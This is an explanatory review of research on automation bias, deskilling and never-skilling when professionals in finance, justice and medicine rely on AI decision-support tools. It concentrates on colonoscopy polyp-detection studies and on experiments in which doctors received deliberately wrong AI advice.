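# Reliance on AI decision support and the loss of professional judgement in finance, justice and medicine

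## Decision-support tools and the ways they can weaken judgement

A decision-support system is software that gives a professional a score, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Banks use them to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial or offend again, and hospitals to find growths on a scan or to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before it is obvious at the bedside. Some are little more than a points table. Others are machine-learning models, which use patterns found in past cases to predict outcomes. All of them make mistakes, and the institutions that use them count on the professional to notice. Years of working with the tool may weaken the judgement needed to do so.

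### From data to a warning

The designer of a tool starts with records of past cases and a formula that turns recorded facts, such as age or previous arrests, into the probability of some outcome. The formula can be simple. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American pretrial tool, adds up points for nine factors. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), the tool's weights appear to come from an ordinary statistical regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

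Before a probability can serve as advice, someone has to choose a threshold above which a case counts as "high risk" or sets off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Statistics can describe this trade-off but cannot determine which side to prefer, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as normative.

Consider a hypothetical hospital that runs a tool on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition it is meant to detect (a base rate of 5%). At the middle threshold, the tool flags 40 of the 50 sick patients (a sensitivity of 80%) and 95 of the 950 healthy ones (a false-positive rate of 10%). Of the 135 warnings, 40 are correct, or about 30%.

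| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 44% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Low | 90% | 20% | 45 | 190 | 19% |

Most warnings are false at every threshold in the table, although the tool is still useful. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by nineteen to one, so false warnings for a small fraction of the healthy outnumber correct warnings for a large fraction of the sick. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of correct warnings is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If the same tool were used at its middle threshold on a ward where 20% of patients have the condition, the share would rise from 30% to 67%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the tool classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly,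 whereas a tool that never raised an alarm would classify 950 correctly but detect none of the sick patients.

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, it detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

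Two further measures do not depend on the threshold. One is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and each row of the table is one point on it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The sepsis model reached 0.63. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial risk tools.

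Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. Among people given a 10% risk of reoffending, about one in ten should reoffend. A tool can be well calibrated but poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people, or the reverse. If 50 of 1,000 patients had the predicted event, a tool that gave every patient a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated on average but no help in telling them apart. Halving every score from a good tool would not change its AUC but would make every probability wrong, which matters a great deal to a judge who reads "20%" as one chance in five. Very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report calibration.

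### Why use a formula

The long-standing reason to use these tools is that unaided professionals often predict no better than a simple formula, and sometimes much worse. The American psychologist Paul Meehl assembled the early evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In one of the studies, on parole in Illinois, the sociologist Burgess took 21 recorded facts about each prisoner and counted how many were favourable. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* includes excerpts from the book that compare this tally with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists forecast success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the tally. When they forecast failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the tally. The psychiatrists could also leave doubtful cases undecided, which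 the tally could not.

Meehl counted between 16 and 20 comparisons of this kind, and in all but one the formula equalled or beat the clinician. He cautioned that nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and that they revealed little about how skilled the clinicians were. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) drew on 136 studies in medicine, psychology, criminal justice and other fields. They counted a difference only if it was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64. In most of the studies the clinician had more information than the formula. The eight studies that favoured the clinician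 had no obvious feature in common that would identify a field where clinicians do better.

These lopsided results compare a person alone with a formula alone, whereas decision support combines the two. The evidence from Meehl's time on that combination is thinner and less clear. Grove and Meehl point out that when a formula predicts that an applicant will do well and an admissions committee predicts the opposite, the committee cannot follow both. If the formula is the better predictor, an override (a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation) will reduce accuracy on average, unless the professional can tell which disagreements are the formula's mistakes. In one study in Meehl's book, by Melton, fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 college freshmen. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula itself, though the difference was of borderline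 significance. However, counsellors who were poor predictors did as well as the good ones when they had the statistical table to work from.

Professionals may notice relevant things that no database records, as when a judge sees a defendant express remorse. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point to "noise" in human judgement: tiredness, or a defendant's manner in court, can sway a prediction while carrying little information. Overriding a formula is useful when the professional has relevant information that the formula lacks, but an observer may be unable to tell such an override from one based on noise.

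### Errors that are hard to see

Professionals will find a tool's mistakes more easily if they can see how it works, but often they can't. One reason is secrecy. Equivant, which sells the COMPAS risk score to American courts, provides limited documentation of how the score works, yet researchers who tried to reconstruct the formula found something close to a simple weighted sum. Publishing the formula would largely remove this kind of opacity.

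Disclosing a model would do little about its complexity. Some models combine a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and a reader with the whole model still could not follow how it reached a particular score. Developers therefore add explanations afterwards, for instance by highlighting the part of a scan that most influenced the output. Sánchez is sceptical of these explanations, which are approximations produced by a separate calculation after the prediction is made. Small changes in the input can alter them, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may raise a doctor's trust without making the doctor better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

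Openness alone would not have exposed the sepsis model's failings either. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time. They may well sense that many are false, but the model gave no alert for the two-thirds of sepsis cases it missed, so they had nothing to question. Someone had to count outcomes across thousands of patients to find those failings.

"Bias" also means one thing for a tool and another for a person. A biased tool errs systematically, in one direction or against one group. Unequal error rates between groups, as in the dispute over COMPAS, are only one form of this. The cause may be prejudice in the historical records, faulty measurement, too few examples of some groups, or the choice of what to predict. Sánchez describes an American health programme whose algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally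 sick white patients, so the algorithm missed many Black patients who needed extra care. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted spending accurately, but its designers had chosen the wrong target, and a doctor could not have detected this from a single score.

The human bias that matters most here is automation bias, a systematic tendency to give a tool's output more weight than it deserves. People with this bias follow the tool's wrong advice or miss what it did not flag, so its errors pass into their decisions. *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people can go on reproducing a system's biased recommendations after they have stopped using it.

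### The person left to supervise

Engineers met this problem before doctors and judges did. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), describes industrial plants and aircraft in which a machine did the routine work while a human operator watched it and took over when something went wrong. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have become an inexperienced one. Takeover is the worst time to discover this, because something has already failed and the unusual situation requires more skill than normal.

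Bainbridge also argued that people recall readily what they use often, and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The supervisors of the first automated plants were former manual operators "riding on their skills", which the next generation would never have had. Laboratory studies had also found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge called it an "impossible task" for operators to check a computer that was installed because it made better decisions than they did, since it is unclear on what basis they could find fault with those decisions.

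It is unclear how far the argument applies to a hospital or a court. Unlike an operator who steps in twice a year, a doctor with a decision-support system still examines the patient and decides every case. But the doctor, too, would rarely find an error. In the invented hospital above, the tool at its middle threshold gives no warning for 865 patients, ten of whom are sick. A doctor who rechecked every unflagged patient would find one missed case in about 86, and would need some discipline to keep looking.

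Aviation researchers tested this concern in experiments. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divided the mistakes people make with automated aids into omission errors, where they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one experiment, 80 students did a simulated flight task with 100 events that required a response. Half of the students had an automated aid that prompted them. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate.

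When the aid gave no prompt on six events, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times. They estimated the aid's reliability at around 82%, below its actual 94%, so blind faith does not explain why they followed it.

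Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid was right on 88 events, and the gain on those outweighed the loss on the other 12. Judging by these figures, if students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped improving overall results once it failed on about one event in five. Students in an experiment are in a very different position from professionals with lives at stake, but the experiment shows that a tool can improve average results while causing new errors.

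Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots of computerised aircraft also made errors when using automation in simulated flights. Those who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Making pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect, however, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

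### Telling the harms apart

People who use a decision-support tool may follow its wrong advice, perform worse once it is turned off, or never learn to do the task themselves. These are different harms, and each requires its own kind of study.

To measure automation bias, researchers need cases where the right answer is known and the tool gets it wrong. They also need to see how the same or comparable professionals handle those cases without the tool, because professionals would have got some of them wrong anyway. This comparison also separates over-reliance, which means following a tool when one's own judgement or a check would have led to a better decision, from the bad luck of trusting a source that is usually right.

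Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work. It shows up only when people work without the tool, so researchers have to test unaided performance before and after a period of use. Preferably, they also test colleagues who never had the tool, because patients and workloads change over the same months. Sánchez's search found direct evidence in one study, in which Polish doctors detected fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI after AI had become routine. Natali (2025) describes deskilling as gradual and often imperceptible, which may partly explain why systematic evidence is so scarce.

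None of these results can substitute for another. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may still read the next scan well alone. A doctor whose unaided skill has faded may still do better with the tool than before having it, in which case patients are better off as long as the tool works.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Before-and-after tests of experienced staff cannot detect it, because trainees have no earlier skill to lose. A study would have to follow trainees who learn with the tool and trainees who learn without it, then test both groups unaided. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, report that there is not yet any direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. They expect it to be harder to spot than deskilling because assessments that assume prior competence would show no decline.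 They distinguish it from mis-skilling, in which a learner accepts the tool's errors as correct.

Performing well with a tool is weak evidence of learning. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis that reports several studies in which people performed better while they had generative AI but showed no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access to it.

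## Finding polyps after the AI is switched off

Colonoscopy has produced the most direct evidence so far on whether doctors lose a skill when a tool takes over part of the work. Endoscopists, the doctors who perform the examination, guide a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel. They withdraw it slowly, looking for polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so endoscopists remove them. Endoscopists record what they find each time, so researchers can compare their results before and after a clinic introduces AI.

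Polyp-detection software analyses the live video and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. Some systems also sound an alert. The endoscopist decides whether the box contains a real polyp and whether to remove it. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them brief. The software cannot mark a polyp that never appears on camera, so the endoscopist still has to look behind every fold.

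Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Results in everyday practice have been less consistent, and Zhou's hospital gave up its system after a three-month trial showed no improvement. These results don't show how well endoscopists who are used to the software work without it.

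### The adenoma detection rate as a measure of skill

The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Researchers cannot count missed adenomas directly because nobody knows how many a patient has, but if two endoscopists see similar patients, the one with the higher ADR is probably missing fewer. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *The single-monitor trial*, cite evidence that each one-percentage-point rise in ADR predicts a 3% fall in interval cancers, which appear after a colonoscopy and before the next one is due.

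ADR depends heavily on who the patients are. In the Polish data discussed below, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but 14.8% of younger ones, and in 30.2% of men but 22.6% of women. ADR is also a crude measure, because a patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with five large ones.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that ADR probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly an endoscopist inspects the bowel. AI can raise the rate by picking out tiny adenomas already in view, without any more thorough inspection, so a high ADR achieved with AI may protect patients less than the same rate achieved without it. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal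 Cancer* (2026), a review of AI in bowel cancer prevention. Henry and East's objection is much weaker when endoscopists work without the software, because their ADR should still reflect their own thoroughness. Unaided ADR is therefore a reasonable test for deskilling, as long as the patients are comparable.

### A six-point fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the clinics introduced the AI with those done in the three months after, on days when it was off. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each clinic, while the endoscopists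 were getting used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found them in about 184, or 39 more. If the unaided rate stayed that low, the relationship between detection rates and interval cancers cited by Liu and colleagues would imply roughly a fifth more of these cancers among patients examined without AI.

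A confidence interval indicates how much of the fall could be due to chance. It can be worked out from the four counts:

1. The fall is 226/795 − 145/648 = 0.2843 − 0.2238 = 0.0605, or about 6 percentage points.
2. A proportion *p* observed in *n* patients has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This gives 0.0160 for the earlier period and 0.0164 for the later one.
3. The two groups consist of different patients, so the squared errors add up. The standard error of the fall is √(0.0160² + 0.0164²) = 0.0229.
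4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 0.0605 ± 0.0449, or from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The interval excludes zero but is wide, ranging from a small drop to a loss of more than a third of the original rate. The calculation also treats every colonoscopy as independent, although procedures by the same endoscopist tend to have similar results. Budzyń and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that gave each endoscopist a separate baseline and adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, meaning that the odds of finding an adenoma (patients with one found divided by patients with none found) were 31% lower after AI arrived.

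### Other explanations for the fall

Neither calculation can show whether AI caused the fall, because other things changed over the same months. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which lowers the expected ADR. More of them were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), which raises the expected ADR by about half a point. For age alone to explain a six-point fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, but the medians suggest a drop of only a few.

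The regression, however, only grouped patients as under 60 or as 60 and over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases. Zhou thinks differences between the patients probably still affected the result. Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to AI-free days.

The clinics' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), suggested that endoscopists might have found less simply because they were tired or hurried. The total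 workload may have grown by less, since these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies and the clinics had stopped doing screening ones. The researchers had no data on withdrawal times, meaning how long endoscopists spend inspecting the bowel on the way out, which would show whether they were rushing.

The fall was also very uneven. Most endoscopists' rates went down and only four went up, but two clinics account for much of the change:

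| Clinic | ADR before AI | Unaided ADR after AI arrived | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58/197 (29.4%) | 33/157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43/198 (21.7%) | 23/110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79/199 (39.7%) | 53/192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46/201 (22.9%) | 36/189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the clinics where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this may be regression to the mean, because a clinic that has an unusually good few months tends to do less well in the next few. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Better endoscopists may have more skill to lose, or their initial rates may have been high by chance. The study had too few procedures per endoscopist to tell which.

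Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is the same proportion as the fall in ADR. The fall was not statistically significant because the counts vary so much between patients. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find it hard to reconcile genuine skill loss with the lack of a significant fall in this measure or in advanced adenomas, which are large or have other features that make cancer more likely. This objection is weak, given that adenomas per colonoscopy and ADR fell by the same proportion.

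Detection of advanced adenomas did stay level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but those averages are based on only about 49 and 41 growths. If detection of these had also fallen by a fifth, the difference would have been 0.013, well within the margin of error of plus or minus 0.03, so the study can't rule out a loss of that size. Another, milder possibility is that endoscopists missed more small adenomas but still found the dangerous ones.

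The results on days with AI are harder to explain by deskilling alone. Endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%) when the software was on. That is about three percentage points higher than on days without AI, but below the 28.4% they achieved before they had the software. Both rates would be expected to fall like this if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the endoscopists were more rushed. Deskilling could also produce the pattern, but only if the software did not make up for the lost skill. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

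Budzyń and colleagues interpret these figures differently, suggesting that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the endoscopists in the comparison groups had been using it on other days and had become worse without it. A large American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), gives some reason to doubt this. It compared randomly chosen veterans' hospitals that received the software with hospitals still waiting for it. ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped hospitals and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Deskilling from the new devices can't explain that gap, because the waiting hospitals didn't have them yet.

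### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI did cause the Polish fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Osmani doubted that clinicians with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. In an eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on. Endoscopists who get used to waiting for the software to mark polyps may keep searching less actively when it is off.

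The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. In one, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for instance to exposing the whole bowel lining. They thought this would become unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills staff need when the tool is missing or wrong. The argument is plausible, but the Polish data show no improvement elsewhere that would offset the lower ADR.

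In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous and are harder to see. The Polish researchers had excluded them from ADR. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions. They described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and said the field needed trials to find out whether the effect was real.

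### No lasting loss in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Before the study, six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000.

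The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, instead of using ADR. This measure does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma, and it includes serrated lesions. But it relies on the endoscopist's estimate of size and leaves out polyps under 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
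|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 304/1,075 (28.3%) | 291/1,088 (26.7%) | 284/1,045 (27.2%) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced (7) | 216/678 (31.9%) | 257/651 (39.5%) | 173/476 (36.3%) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the software. The researchers hoped this gain would last, but it did not. The rise in the group's detection rate from 31.9% to 36.3% in the final phase mainly reflects who did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven endoscopists performed 25 or fewer in that phase, while two with high rates performed more than 110 each. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio is close to 1.

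Three of the experienced endoscopists had lower rates after using AI than before, and three had higher ones. The overall fall of 1.1 points may have little to do with skill. A smaller share of their patients in the final phase were having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer (8.0%, down from 11.4%), and endoscopists find polyps in about half of such patients. That change alone would lower the rate by around 0.8 points.

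By the usual standard, the Norwegian and Polish studies don't clearly disagree. The Norwegian odds ratio is close to 1 and the Polish one is well below it, but their intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. At the bottom of the Norwegian interval, the experienced endoscopists' rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as far as in Poland. The Norwegian odds ratio is 1.35 times the Polish one, and the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.98 to 1.86, which just includes 1.

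The two studies also differed in how far AI had been withdrawn. The Polish endoscopists worked without it on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once the software has gone. If it disappeared within a few weeks, an average over a final phase of about 174 colonoscopies per experienced endoscopist could easily hide it. The size threshold might also matter. If endoscopists accustomed to AI overlook more adenomas under 5 mm but no more of the larger ones, ADR would fall and the Norwegian measure would not.

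Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill they keep using. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that early-career ones often responded to every alert, while most late-career ones found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that veterans are the least likely to become dependent. That makes the Norwegian result less reassuring about younger doctors and the Polish result more surprising, because the Polish endoscopists were also veterans.

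### Three years of alternating in Japan

A Japanese study had a schedule closer to the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it. The researchers matched patients on characteristics that affect ADR, such as age and sex, which left 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without. They classed endoscopists whose ADR had been at least 25% before AI arrived as high detectors and the rest as low detectors.

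The researchers tracked changes over time with a cumulative sum, a running score that moves one way when an endoscopist finds an adenoma and the other way when the endoscopist does not. A steady drift shows that performance is above or below a chosen standard. With AI, both high and low detectors improved. Without it, detection did not decline in either group. The high detectors improved, and the low detectors showed no significant change.

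The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), in the same journal, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. It also described the fall in the Polish study as especially marked among less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was highly experienced. "Robust" is too strong, because the Japanese study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists may improve naturally over three years. Such improvement could hide a small loss from AI. The editorial also acknowledges that the research team included developers of the software.

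Endoscopists at the hospital had an overall ADR of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without it, according to a conference report on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). But Henry and East noticed that the most serious growths were more common in the group without AI. High-grade adenomas, whose cells look closest to cancer, made up 4.6% in that group and 3.0% in the group with AI, while invasive cancers made up 1.8% and 0.7%. Henry and East suggested that the software might distract endoscopists with trivial growths.

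The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives the underlying counts as 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, and 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. Each group had 2,356 patients, so the percentages appear to be shares of all the growths found, not of patients. If so, much of the difference in high-grade adenomas arises because endoscopists using AI found more small growths, which made the serious ones a smaller share of the total.

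The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss. Even after matching, one group had nearly twice as many as the other. The researchers attribute this to unmeasured differences between the patients, because the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across and endoscopists are unlikely to miss growths that large. They are probably right, but matching may also have left other differences that affect the comparison of detection rates.

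### A trial that could settle the question

The three studies give no good evidence that experienced endoscopists permanently lose the ability to find polyps. They may temporarily find fewer, perhaps mainly fewer small adenomas, while switching between AI-assisted and unaided work. The Polish result supports this, the Norwegian result is compatible with it, and the Japanese result is weak evidence against it. Yuichi Mori co-authored the Polish and Norwegian papers and the Japanese conference report, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers.

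Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which participants switch between conditions in a random order. To study deskilling, it would be most important to randomise the endoscopists or their clinics, not just the patients. One group would use AI for several months while the other carried on without it, and then both would work without AI during the same weeks. Continuing the unaided period for some months would show whether any loss of skill is temporary. The researchers would also need to record withdrawal times and the size of each adenoma. In a smaller group of patients, a second endoscopist could repeat the examination straight away to measure directly how many growths the first had missed.

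Such a trial would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 to detect a fall half that size. These figures assume that every procedure is independent. The actual numbers would be higher because procedures by the same endoscopist resemble one another. A trial of this size is feasible in American veterans' hospitals, where Dominitz and colleagues had data from 816 endoscopists at 139 randomly assigned hospitals, but they could not determine whether deskilling had occurred. A similar study with scheduled AI-free days at the hospitals equipped with AI could provide the missing comparison.

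## Doctors given wrong AI advice

The colonoscopy studies tested doctors with the software switched off. Other studies test how doctors respond when the software is on but gives wrong advice. A good tool makes too few mistakes to study easily on real patients, so researchers plant errors in its advice and count how many doctors follow them.

### Radiologists and a simulated tool

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw what they believed were an AI system's ratings, but the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

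| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience helped, but they still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's advice was wrong.

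The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested radiologists without AI, the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported. If, for example, the inexperienced group would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly without AI, then right advice raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 45.

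Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of tools in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong AI advice can sway radiologists at every level, but not how often this happens in a clinic. The problem is also not unique to AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally under either label.

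Later studies included the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Thirty readings per group is too few to conclude that wrong AI advice doesn't affect very experienced readers, and the mammography results suggest it does.

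AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. These are omission errors like those of the students in the NASA flight experiment, though the researchers in the screening study had deliberately filled the test set with AI mistakes.

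Wrong advice can affect a doctor's decision even when the doctor reads the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation in which trainees saw misleading estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. A study that recorded only their image ratings would have missed these changes.

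### Errors in chatbot advice

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can suggest diagnoses for almost any written case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of their effect on 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which taught them to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

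Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was twice as large, or about 29 points for the first-choice diagnosis.

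The course did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because every doctor had taken it. The trial also had no group working without the chatbot, so it is unclear whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from their admission records. They worked first alone, then with ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally with the model's reasoning as well. The blood specialists started with high scores and did not improve significantly. Less experienced doctors and specialists in other fields improved so much that their scores no longer differed significantly from those of the blood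 specialists.

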